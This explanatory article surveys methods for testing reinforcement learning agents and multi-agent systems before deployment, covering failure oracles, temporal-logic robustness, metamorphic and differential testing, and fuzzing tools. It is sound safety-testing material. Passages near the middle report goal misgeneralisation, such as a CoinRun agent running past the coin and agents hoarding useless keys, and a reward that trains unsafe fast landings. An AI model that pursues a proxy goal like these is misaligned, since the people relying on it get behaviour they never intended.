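# Testing reinforcement learning agents and agent-based systems before deployment

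## What are these systems, and why are they hard to test?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use RL for tasks such as robot control, drone navigation and driverless cars. An agent-based system is one whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting agents, whether or not those agents learn. Examples include a team of warehouse robots, a simulated population, and a group of chatbots sharing a job. Testing such a system before deployment means running it under chosen conditions, usually in a simulator, and judging from the results whether people can rely on it. The testing methods come from software engineering, control engineering, aviation safety and statistics, so the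 vocabulary is mixed.

### A walking robot

BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that must cross uneven ground, is a standard subject for this kind of testing. *Bipedal Walker*, a page in the documentation of Farama Gymnasium, a public library of RL environments, gives the rules. At every time step the agent receives 24 numbers, which describe the motion of the hull, the position and speed of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten laser range readings. It returns four numbers between −1 and 1, which set the motor speeds for two hips and two knees. The agent earns points for moving forward, a little over 300 if it reaches the far end. It loses a small amount for using the motors and 100 points for falling.

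The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state of the walker is everything the physics simulator needs in order to compute the next instant.
- A is the set of actions, here all combinations of four motor speeds.
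- P gives the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference.
- R is the reward function.
- γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, written π, which in most current work is a neural network. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing π to maximise the expected sum of rewards from a starting state s₀, V(s₀) = E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. If there is a discount factor γ, each term is multiplied by γᵗ.

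A policy seldom receives the whole state. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software tool for testing policies, therefore adds an observation function that maps the full state to the part the agent receives. The walker's 24 numbers include no coordinates and no information about the ground beyond the range readings, so the policy can receive the same numbers in two different situations.

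An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end. *DreamTest* (2026), which trains a model to predict where agents will fail, describes a general scheme in which an episode ends when the agent completes the task, fails, or runs out of time. A trajectory is the record of an episode. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) writes it as an alternating list of states, actions and rewards, ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, r₁, a₂, s₂, r₂, …⟩.

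The tester varies the environment configuration, the settings that determine how an episode starts. For the walker, Kang and colleagues use 15 continuous numbers, which include a description of the terrain. They counted a failure whenever the robot fell within 300 steps. The policy they tested, a network with 690,000 weights, failed on 1.6% of randomly drawn configurations. A configuration differs from the network's input, which is a new observation at every step. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) stress this difference in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They set the configuration once and change nothing after the agent's first action, so that the scenario stays authentic.

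### Systems of many agents

When several agents learn by reinforcement in the same environment, the Markov decision process becomes a stochastic game. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behaviour, defines this as a game in which the agents share one set of states, each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ and reward function Rᵢ, and the next state depends on the joint action (a₁, …, a_N). If the agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Each agent's partners are part of its environment, so retraining one agent changes the transition probabilities that all the others face. Passing a test with one set of partners may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will perform with another.

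Agent-based models are simulations that researchers build to study a population. *Eco3S* (2026), a framework for simulating economies and societies, lists the standard components as a set of agents, the relationships among them, and the environment they share. In an epidemic model, the agents might be a million simulated people with rules about when to go to work and whom to meet. *MALBO* (2025), a work on assembling teams of language models, distinguishes agent-based models, which serve mainly to understand collective behaviour, from other multi-agent systems, which solve problems. Deploying an epidemic model means relying on its output, for instance to decide whether to close schools, rather than having it act in the world. Tests need to check how well it represents the people it simulates.

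Groups of language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model is a neural network that produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on one as the model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls external tools, stores intermediate results and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) gives the example of ChatDev, in which several such agents write and debug software together. *MALBO* describes Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent plans and sub-agents gather information in parallel.

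These kinds of system overlap. *Eco3S* describes a shift in agent-based modelling from hand-written rules to RL agents, and discusses agents built on language models alongside them. A simulated town whose inhabitants are language models is an agent-based model and also a group of language-model agents, so it has the testing problems of both.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

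A trained policy is hard to test because it has no specification that defines the right output for every input, as a sorting routine does. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy's logic as learned, not coded. For a walking agent, nobody has written down the correct speed for the left knee at step 57, and many different gaits will cross the same ground. Lin and colleagues point out that RL only scores an action and never labels it right or wrong, so training does not supply the correct answers either. The tester has to judge the whole trajectory by some rule, called the test oracle, and choosing that rule is itself a problem.

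Mazouni and colleagues observe that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls, as in image classification, where a mistake on one picture has no effect on the next. Those methods are less helpful for the walker, which runs in a closed loop with its environment, so each action changes what the policy receives afterwards. If each of 1,600 steps carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, about 15% of episodes would fail. Real mistakes are not independent. A stumble tilts the hull, which produces observations that were rare in training and makes the next action more likely to be a bad one. But a good policy also recovers from stumbles, so an odd action at one step is weak evidence of a fault.

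The environment may be random, and so may the policy, if it draws its actions from a probability distribution. The same configuration can then pass in one run and fail in the next. Betten and colleagues make results repeatable by fixing the simulator's random seed as part of the test case and always taking the policy's most likely action, but this misses any failure that occurs only when the policy draws a less likely action. Training is random too, so two runs of the same training program typically produce policies that behave differently. Test results therefore apply only to the trained network that was tested, and engineers can't rely on them after retraining it.

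Exhaustive testing is infeasible even for a toy problem like the walker. Trying ten values for each of its 15 configuration numbers would require 10¹⁵ test cases. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, random testing ran about 445,000 walker episodes in 12 hours. At that rate, running every case would take roughly three million years. Realistic simulators are far slower. In CARLA, a driving simulator in which 66 numbers describe the route, the weather and the other vehicles, only 2,377 episodes ran in 12 hours, or one every 18 seconds.

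RL researchers most often report average reward, which is a poor guide to safety. If a walking agent scored 300 points for every successful walk and −100 for every fall, a policy that fell in 1.6% of episodes would average 293.6, about 2% short of perfect. Whether that matters depends on how much harm a fall would do outside the simulator. Reward can also fail to distinguish a comfortable success from a near miss. In Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Lin and colleagues found that all successful tests produced the same reward. A reward function may itself encourage unsafe behavior. Gross and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft whose reward puts too much weight on landing fast, so the trained policy hits the surface at high speed.

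These problems get worse when agents interact. Ten agents with four possible actions each have over a million joint actions at every step. Faults can also arise between agents, even when each one behaves correctly. For example, two delivery robots that each give way as they should may block a doorway indefinitely when they meet, and testing them one at a time would never reveal this.

Research has concentrated on the easier cases. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025 and found that most concerned single agents. They also criticised the field's reliance on simple tasks and its lack of validation in real applications. Results on the walker are therefore good evidence of how testing methods work, but much weaker evidence of how well they would work on a robot in a hospital corridor.

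### Four things a tester may want

The question "Is it safe?" can mean several things, which need different evidence. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a notation for most of them. (Cyber-physical systems combine software with physical machinery, as cars and aircraft do.) Let x be a sequence of disturbances, meaning anything in the environment that the tester can vary, such as terrain, sensor noise or the behaviour of other road users. Let f(x) be the resulting trajectory and ψ the safety property, so that f(x) ∉ ψ means a failure.

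| Aim | Formal statement | For the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure | Some x with f(x) ∉ ψ | A terrain on which the robot falls |
| Estimate how often failures occur | The probability that f(x) ∉ ψ when x follows its distribution in use, p(x) | A fall in 1.6% of random configurations |
| Prove that none can occur | f(x) ∈ ψ for every permitted x | No terrain within stated limits makes the robot fall |
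| Show that the test setting resembles use | The simulated f and p are close enough to the real ones | A built robot falls about as often as the simulated one |

Finding a failure, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, is the most modest aim and often the most useful to an engineer, who can study the failure and repair the policy. One counterexample refutes a claim of perfect safety, but even a large collection of them doesn't show how often the system would fail in ordinary use, because a search for failures finds more of them than ordinary use would. Corso and colleagues also define a variant, the search for the most likely failure, which looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that end in failure. This keeps engineers from working on a fall that requires terrain that is very unlikely to occur.

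A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. A Stanford AI Lab overview of the same methods lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe in that case. An estimated failure rate partly answers this, but it holds only for the p(x) used to estimate it. The walker's 1.6% rate applies to terrain generated at random by a particular program, and the rate on gravel or wet grass would be different.

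A proof removes uncertainty about untested cases, but it still depends on assumptions. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in environment E. The guarantee applies only to the environment as someone specified it. If the real ground is softer than E allows, a robot may fall even though the theorem is still true.

The practical value of the other three results depends on how closely the test resembles actual use. A US National Research Council committee, in a National Academies report on the reliability of computer simulations, called checking this validation and defined it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". A simulator can therefore be accurate enough to compare two gaits but not to predict how often a motor will overheat. The committee also warned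 that when a problem has many parameters, virtually any new case is an extrapolation beyond the available observations. That warning applies to nearly everything in this field, including the walker, with its 15 numbers, and the car, with its 66.

### Access, and the two meanings of "verification"

How much the tester can see limits which of these aims they can achieve. In white-box testing, the tester knows the system's internals, such as the network's weights, and can reason about them mathematically. In black-box testing, the tester can only supply inputs and observe the results. Grey-box testing lies between the two. One reason to use black-box testing is that the tester doesn't have permission to see the internals. The Stanford AI Lab describes tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers had no access to the simulator's state and could influence events only through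 the seed of its random-number generator. This arrangement suits companies that don't want to reveal how their product works.

The other reason is the size of the networks. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for testers to analyze their weights, so even a tester with access to every weight may have to treat the network as a black box. Sampling alone can rarely prove that a system has no failures, because complete coverage might take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs.

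"Verification" has two meanings in this literature. Researchers who work on policies and control systems usually mean formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. For the walker, formal verification would try to show that the robot cannot fall under stated conditions. People who build simulations often mean code verification, which the National Research Council committee defined as determining whether a program correctly implements the intended algorithms. In the walker's case, this would check that the physics program computes gravity and joint forces as intended. Code verification relies largely on test problems with known solutions, and the committee stated that a complex program can pass many of them without being proved free of errors.

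## What counts as a failure?

Every test result for an RL agent depends on the test oracle, which Betten and colleagues write as a function. A test case x fixes the starting state and the simulator's random seed, exec(x, π) is the trajectory that policy π produces from it, and a testing criterion TC turns the trajectory into 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)) ∈ {0, 1}

Because TC applies to the whole trajectory, it can penalise a near miss halfway through an episode that ended well. The same policy can have very different failure counts under different choices of TC.

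### Crashes and forbidden states

The simplest criterion is a list of states that the agent must never enter. Any trajectory that contains one is a failure. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules for several standard control tasks. A Cart Pole episode fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units. A simulated walking robot fails if it falls or bends a joint past its limit. These rules are easy to check and don't require a judgment about how the agent should have moved.

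Benchmarks often count different kinds of failure together. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and nothing in the task can crash. He and colleagues recorded a safety violation when the car hadn't reached the top within 200 steps. In CARLA, Kang and colleagues counted a crash if the car hit something or didn't arrive within 200 steps. A car that never left the kerb would count the same as one that hit another vehicle. Anyone using such a count as safety evidence should first separate the collisions from the timeouts.

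Some tasks have no usable forbidden state. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) used four games played by teams of learned agents. Two of the games define no failure condition and always run for a fixed number of steps. In the other two, the failure condition occurred in every recorded episode, so it could not distinguish a good testing method from a bad one. They therefore used reward instead of a failure condition.

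### Reward below a threshold

Gross, Betten and Spieker first run the policy on randomly drawn configurations and record the total reward of each episode. A later episode fails if its reward falls below a threshold θ based on those rewards. One choice is θ = μ − kσ, where μ is the mean reward, σ is the standard deviation and k sets how severe a failure must be. With k = 2, their trained teams failed in 0% to 5.6% of random episodes, depending on the game and the training method.

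This threshold measures how unusual an episode is for one policy, so it can mislead when the policy is poor. The walking robot scores 300 for a success and −100 for a fall. If it falls in 1.6% of episodes, then μ = 293.6, σ ≈ 50 and θ ≈ 193, so every fall counts as a failure. If it falls in 30% of episodes, then μ = 180, σ ≈ 183 and θ ≈ −187, so no fall counts. For this robot, the rule stops counting falls once they occur in 20% of episodes.

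The other choice is to set θ at a low quantile of the recorded rewards. Gross, Betten and Spieker used the 5th percentile to compare testing methods fairly, because the baseline failure rate under μ − kσ varies with the shape of the reward distribution. With the 5th percentile, random testing has a failure rate of about 5% by construction, though tied rewards pushed it to 8.6% in one game. Even an excellent policy would fail 5% of random tests, so this rate doesn't measure the policy's safety. A low total reward also doesn't show whether one agent acted badly or the team failed to coordinate.

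### Requirements with a margin

To state a requirement precisely, engineers often use signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time. Its operator G means "at every moment in this interval" and F means "at some moment in this interval". If d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the requirement to stay at least 2 metres from other vehicles throughout a five-second manoeuvre is G₍₀,₅₎(d(t) ≥ 2).

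A trajectory either satisfies this formula or violates it, and a robustness score, ρ, measures by how much. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the score as a signed distance from violation, positive if the property holds with a margin and negative if the trajectory violates it. *TGPO* (2025), which trains agents to satisfy such formulas, credits the score to Donzé and Maler (2010). *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the rules for computing it. A basic condition f(x) ≥ c scores f(x) − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, like a long chain of "and", and "eventually" takes the maximum.

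For the 2-metre rule, the tester subtracts 2 from each distance and keeps the smallest result. Here are three invented trajectories, with distances in metres:

| Trajectory | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Smallest d − 2 (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | −0.8 |
| C | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.2 | −0.3 |

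Trajectory A passes with 30 centimetres to spare, while B and C fail. The margin helps in a search for failures because a drop from 4.0 to 0.3 shows the tests are getting closer to a violation, even though both episodes pass. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual approach as an optimisation problem in which the tester looks for the starting condition and inputs that minimise the score.

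Turning a rule written in English into a score involves judgements that the rule leaves open. In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driverless cars, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) score a clearance violation by its size at the worst moment, which is the robustness with its sign reversed. This makes B (0.8) worse than C (0.3). They also tried adding up the violations over time, which makes C (4 × 0.3 = 1.2) worse than B. For the rule that a car must stay on the road, they added a term for distance, because the area of the car lying off the road stops growing once the whole car has left it. Combining two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of their two numbers, which is a problem if one is in metres and the other in metres per second.

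Requirements can also conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. Under a rule against leaving the lane, this would count as a failure, although the car did the right thing. They therefore rank the rules and give each one a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In an example with four rules, the weights are 8 for avoiding collisions, 4 for the next rule and 1 each for the last two. The total penalty for breaking all three lower rules is 6, less than the 8 for a collision.

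### Comparing an agent with itself on an easier task

Forbidden states, reward thresholds and temporal formulas can identify a bad episode, but they do not show whether a better policy would have avoided it. Finding the best possible policy would answer that, but nobody can compute it for most tasks. Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking how two outputs relate instead of whether either is correct. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n!, it should return r·(n + 1) for (n + 1)!, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either factorial.

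*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to policies. An agent that succeeds at a task should also succeed at an easier version of it. A state t is called a relaxation of state s if, for any policy starting from s, some policy does at least as well from t. On a simulated highway, removing a car ahead of the agent produces a relaxation, because the agent could make the same decisions and still get through.

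The proof is short. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and let P\*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. Since t is easier, P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). Now suppose that π fails more often from t than from s. Then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

so some other policy would do better from t, and π has a fault there. The tester needs only to estimate P(π, s) and P(π, t) by running the policy, and never has to know P\*.

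Eniser and colleagues tried this on the highway, a lunar lander and the two-legged walker. For each test state they generated up to 500 slightly harder versions, for instance by adding a car at a safe distance, and looked for one that the policy handled better. The highway task is small enough for exact computation, so they could check the method against a perfect oracle. The method found 553 of the 589 faulty states in an average run, or 94%. In the lunar lander task, at least half of the policy's crashes were unavoidable under any policy, so an oracle that counted every crash as a fault would have been wrong about many of them.

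The method does not detect a policy that crashes on both the hard and the easy version. As Gross and colleagues write in describing the Gimitest tool, metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. The method also depends on the "easier" version being easier. That follows directly on the highway, but for the walker Eniser and colleagues assumed that smoother ground is easier, which is plausible but unproven. They wrote their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, later generated such oracles automatically for classical planning, where a formal model of the task is available.

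Metamorphic relations can also apply to how a robot carries out a task. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) tested five models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Over more than 11,000 simulated runs, it compared five such relations with ordinary checks of whether the robot had completed its task. The ordinary checks were still better for determining completion, but the relations revealed safety and consistency problems in the movements.

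### Comparing an agent with a challenger

Differential testing runs two programs that should do the same job and investigates where they disagree. This is difficult for a policy because it requires a good second agent, and training one from scratch may take weeks. DELTA, a tool by He et al., reduces this time by reusing the records of earlier tests. It first runs an ordinary search for crashes and keeps every trajectory. It then trains a challenger on these trajectories by offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of records without further contact with the environment. The challenger can outperform the agent that produced its data because it can combine a good opening from one episode with a good ending from another.

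DELTA then runs both agents from the same starting state and reports an issue if the challenger's trajectory earns more reward:

R(τ_challenger) > R(τ_tested) + δ

In two-hour runs on five simulated control tasks, DELTA reported an average of 2,518 issues per environment, from 106 in Cart Pole to 5,450 in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum. The Acrobot challengers were no better than the tested agent on average, but a challenger only has to outperform that agent from particular starting states to reveal an issue.

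These issues are much milder than crashes. He and colleagues set δ to zero, so any advantage counts. Mountain Car deducts one point per step, so a challenger that reaches the hilltop one step sooner exposes an issue. He and colleagues also counted each starting state separately. When they grouped the tested agent's trajectories by similarity, the 3,752 issues in Mountain Car fell into three or four patterns of behaviour.

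The issues still helped repair the agents. He et al. retrained each agent on the trajectories in which its challenger had done better, then repeated the tests it had failed. In these repeated tests, failures of a two-legged robot called Walker2D fell from 252 to 6. A new two-hour search for crashes found 105 new ones, an improvement but a much smaller one than the repeated tests suggested.

DELTA assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic, so one run of each agent settles which is better. In a random environment, the challenger may win by luck, so He and colleagues propose running each agent five times and reporting an issue only if a statistical test finds the challenger's rewards higher at the 5% level. This produced 88 issues on a hopping robot in random wind, compared with 1,739 for the same robot without wind. A 5% test will still raise some false alarms when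 DELTA applies it to many starting states.

### Failures that no agent could avoid

A search for failures tends to produce impossible tests. For example, a simulated car that starts one metre from a wall at full speed will crash under any policy. Betten and colleagues point out that such a test gives no information about the quality of the policy. They call a test solvable if some sequence of actions passes it, and they confirm this by running a set of policies and keeping only the tests that at least one of them passes. They score a test's difficulty as the share of policies that fail it, so a test that four out of five policies fail scores 0.8. If all five fail, the test scores zero because it has not been shown to be solvable.

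Kang and colleagues used a simpler version in their July 2026 benchmark of fuzzing methods. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same configuration. The second policy's success is good evidence that the task was possible. If it also fails, the task may have been impossible or both policies may have the same weakness, and the rule discards the crash either way. Shared weaknesses are plausible because policies for the same task often train in the same simulator, where the same situations are rare for both.

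The failure rates that Kang and colleagues report indicate roughly how many crashes the rule could hide. On random configurations, their second policies never failed in Mountain Car or on the walker, so the rule would discard few if any of the crashes found by random testing there. In CARLA, the second policy failed 2.5% of the time and the tested policy 7.2%. The rule would discard about 2.5% of the tested policy's crashes if the two policies failed independently, and 35% (2.5 ÷ 7.2) if the tested policy failed every time the second one did. A search that concentrates on difficult configurations could raise that share further.

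Whether to apply such a filter depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer repairing a policy is right to ignore crashes that no policy could avoid, but someone estimating how often a robot will hurt people should include them, because an unavoidable crash does the same damage. A test may also begin in a position where a crash is already unavoidable, but which a more careful policy would never have reached.

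### When the oracle itself is wrong

An oracle is usually a program, so it can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined this risk by planting defects in the scoring code of a benchmark for language-model agents and of a small artificial task. Its checks caught 54 of the 57 planted defects that were shown to change the code's behavior. A scoring program can also implement a bad rule correctly, which is harder to detect.

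Reward-based oracles are especially likely to miss flaws in the reward, because they judge the agent by the same standard that trained it. Suppose that the spacecraft trained to land too fast earns 100 points for landing and loses one for every second in the air. A violent landing after 20 seconds scores 80, and a gentle one after 50 seconds scores 50. If the tester sets a threshold from the policy's own record, the violent landings will pass and a gentle one would fail. DELTA would miss the fault too. It would ignore a challenger that landed gently and report an issue when a challenger hit the ground even sooner, and retraining on that result would make the spacecraft more dangerous. He and colleagues treat the design of the reward function as a separate problem. They suggest that users add any missing concern to the reward and run DELTA again, but someone must first notice the omission.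 A separate limit on touchdown speed would expose the fault.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new settings but pursues a different goal that earned the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another of the paper's games, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had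 twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went on collecting keys they couldn't use.

A crash oracle would pass the CoinRun agent because the agent reaches the end of the level unharmed. A reward oracle would fail the agent, but only if the tester thought to move the coin. The second-policy rule might then discard the failure, because another policy trained on the same levels would probably run past the coin too.

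Later in 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the work to other kinds of learning system, including a language model, in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it kept receiving negative reward.

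## How do testers search a simulator for failures?

Once a tester has a simulator and an oracle, the simplest way to look for failures is to draw configurations at random and run them. This works well on the walker, which falls about once in every 60 random episodes. It takes much longer with a better policy or a slower simulator. If a driving policy failed once in 10,000 episodes, finding one failure in CARLA at 18 seconds an episode would take about two days. Most research on testing policies therefore looks for ways to choose configurations that are more likely to cause failures than random ones. But a method that takes a long time to choose each configuration may find fewer failures than one that runs more episodes in the same time.

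### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing came from ordinary software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program thousands of altered inputs to make it crash. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, describe a version for policies. Applied to the walker, the loop runs as follows:

1. The tester fills a pool with starting configurations, called seeds, usually drawn at random.
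2. The fuzzer picks a seed. Each seed has a score, its energy, and the fuzzer picks high-energy seeds more often.
3. It alters the seed slightly, for instance by raising one stretch of ground. This is called mutation.
4. It runs the policy from the altered configuration until the episode ends, and records the trajectory.
5. The oracle decides whether the episode failed. The fuzzer saves any failure, updates the energies, and may add the altered configuration to the pool.

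Unlike random testing, a fuzzer can build on near misses. If the robot stumbles on one terrain but recovers, the fuzzer can give that terrain more energy, return to it and make it slightly worse. This helps only if failures lie close together and near misses lead towards them. Lin and colleagues tested whether failures lie close together by running up to 100,000 tests on each of several agents in three simple tasks. Many failures formed solid blocks in the space of configurations, but others were isolated points, which a fuzzer working outwards from near misses can easily skip.

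### What guides a fuzzer

MDPFuzz, by Pang and colleagues, steers its search towards low reward and unfamiliar states. It measures familiarity with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the states visited so far as overlapping bell-shaped distributions. A state counts as new if its probability density under the model is low. This calculation can be slow. On Humanoid, a simulated robot whose starting pose takes 47 numbers to describe, Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz needed about 553 seconds to analyse a single test case. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched off the mixture model.

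Kang and colleagues report that Mazouni and colleagues replicated MDPFuzz and found that simpler fuzzing rules often found more crashes and ran faster than the original novelty guidance. Kang and colleagues used the updated version in their benchmark, so MDPFuzz's good results there are probably better evidence for low-compute reward guidance than for the mixture model.

CureFuzz, the tool by He and colleagues, measures novelty with two small neural networks. One, T, has random weights that never change. The other, P, trains during fuzzing to reproduce T's output. The novelty of a state s is the prediction error:

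E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

T's output has no meaning in itself. P can match it only on states similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. A configuration's novelty score is the average error over all the states in its episode. CureFuzz combines this score with an estimate of how likely a seed is to produce a crash. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the complexity of the environment, but the fuzzer still has to train a network while it tests.

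The fuzzer SeqDivFuzz is designed to save simulator time by stopping episodes early if they look like repeats. While an episode is running, a neural network compares its states with those of earlier episodes.

Quality-diversity search keeps a collection of tests that produce different behaviours, and looks for the worst result within each kind of behaviour. For a simulated walker, a tester might group episodes by average speed and hull angle, then keep the lowest-reward test in each group. This encourages exploration of new gaits even after the search has found many falls in an old one. The tester has to choose the behaviour measures by hand, and Kang and colleagues point out that this makes the method harder to apply to a new task.

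Li and colleagues replaced mutation with a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. The model learns what normal configurations look like. It is then trained further, with rewards for generating configurations that lead to unusual states. Lin and colleagues had trouble getting this training to converge. When the model produced tests outside the permitted range, they moved those tests to the edge of the range, as the model's developers recommend. On Mountain Car, the model found a failure in only one of 20 experiments.

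### Searching through episodes

Fuzzers like these alter the start of an episode and leave the rest to the policy. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that searches over entire episodes. Its genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate episodes, each a sequence of states and actions, and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones.

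To combine two episodes, STARLA needs a point where one can plausibly continue as the other. It finds this point from the policy's Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow each action in a given state. Two states count as equivalent if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d controls how coarse the grouping is. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 7.2 for "left" and 3.9 for "right" matches one with 7.8 and 3.1, because both pairs round up to 8 and 4. STARLA can then join the beginning of one episode to the end of the other.

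STARLA uses three scores to guide its search. It selects for episodes with low reward, episodes in which the policy's two best actions were nearly tied, and episodes that a classifier predicts are likely to fail. STARLA trains this classifier to predict failure from the groups of states an episode contains.

A joined episode may be impossible, so STARLA replays the final candidates in the simulator. If the policy departs from the planned action, STARLA shows it the planned state in place of the simulator's and checks whether it then takes the planned action. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this substitution by arguing that the two states are usually very similar and that real sensors are noisy. The substitution still weakens the evidence, because some crashes then depend on observations that the simulator did not produce.

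STARLA found 2,861 faulty episodes in Cart Pole, compared with 2,291 for random testing. In Mountain Car, it found 657, compared with 591. Both methods ran the same number of episodes, counting the random ones STARLA uses to start its search. The agents were weak, and random testing found a fault in about a third of the Cart Pole episodes, so the results provide little evidence of how well STARLA finds rare failures. STARLA also assumes that the agent chooses from a short list of actions, so it can't test the walker, whose motor speeds are continuous.

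In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) first solve the task without the policy. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their program tries one action after another until Mario dies, then backs up to the last point with an untried action. It repeats this until it completes the level. If actions have random results, the program tries each one several times. It takes 22 tries to have a 90% chance of seeing, at least once, an outcome that occurs 10% of the time.

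The points where the program had to back up are called boundary states. Mario can still survive from a boundary state, but at least one available action can lead to a state where death is unavoidable. One example is the last moment when a jump would clear a pit. To test a policy, Tappler and colleagues replay the recorded actions as far as a boundary state, then let the policy play for 40 steps. They run each test ten times. Further tests start a few steps before or after the boundary, or vary the actions leading up to it.

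An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the basic tests, and one with a larger set of moves failed about 38%. The early boundary states, which the agents had met most often in training, caused the fewest problems. Finding the boundary states took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a cluster. The method therefore takes little compute to test whether a policy can recover from danger, but the failure rates don't measure how often the policy would get into danger on its own.

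### Predicting failures without running them

If each episode takes a lot of time or compute, a tester can train a surrogate model to predict results and run only the tests most likely to reveal a failure. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduces Indago, a tool that trains a small neural network as the surrogate, using logs from the agent's own training. Training usually varies the configuration from one episode to the next, so the log contains thousands of configurations marked pass or fail. This approach builds on earlier work that learned a failure predictor from weaker versions of an agent. Indago leaves out the earliest records because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere.

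Indago then searches for the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure, and runs the simulator only after this search. In one method, called hill climbing, it makes several small changes to a configuration, keeps the version with the highest prediction and repeats. It can also calculate which input has the strongest effect on the prediction. In Biagiola and Tonella's example, a parking agent has to reach space 20. If the car's initial heading has the strongest effect, Indago changes the heading, perhaps until the car faces away from the space.

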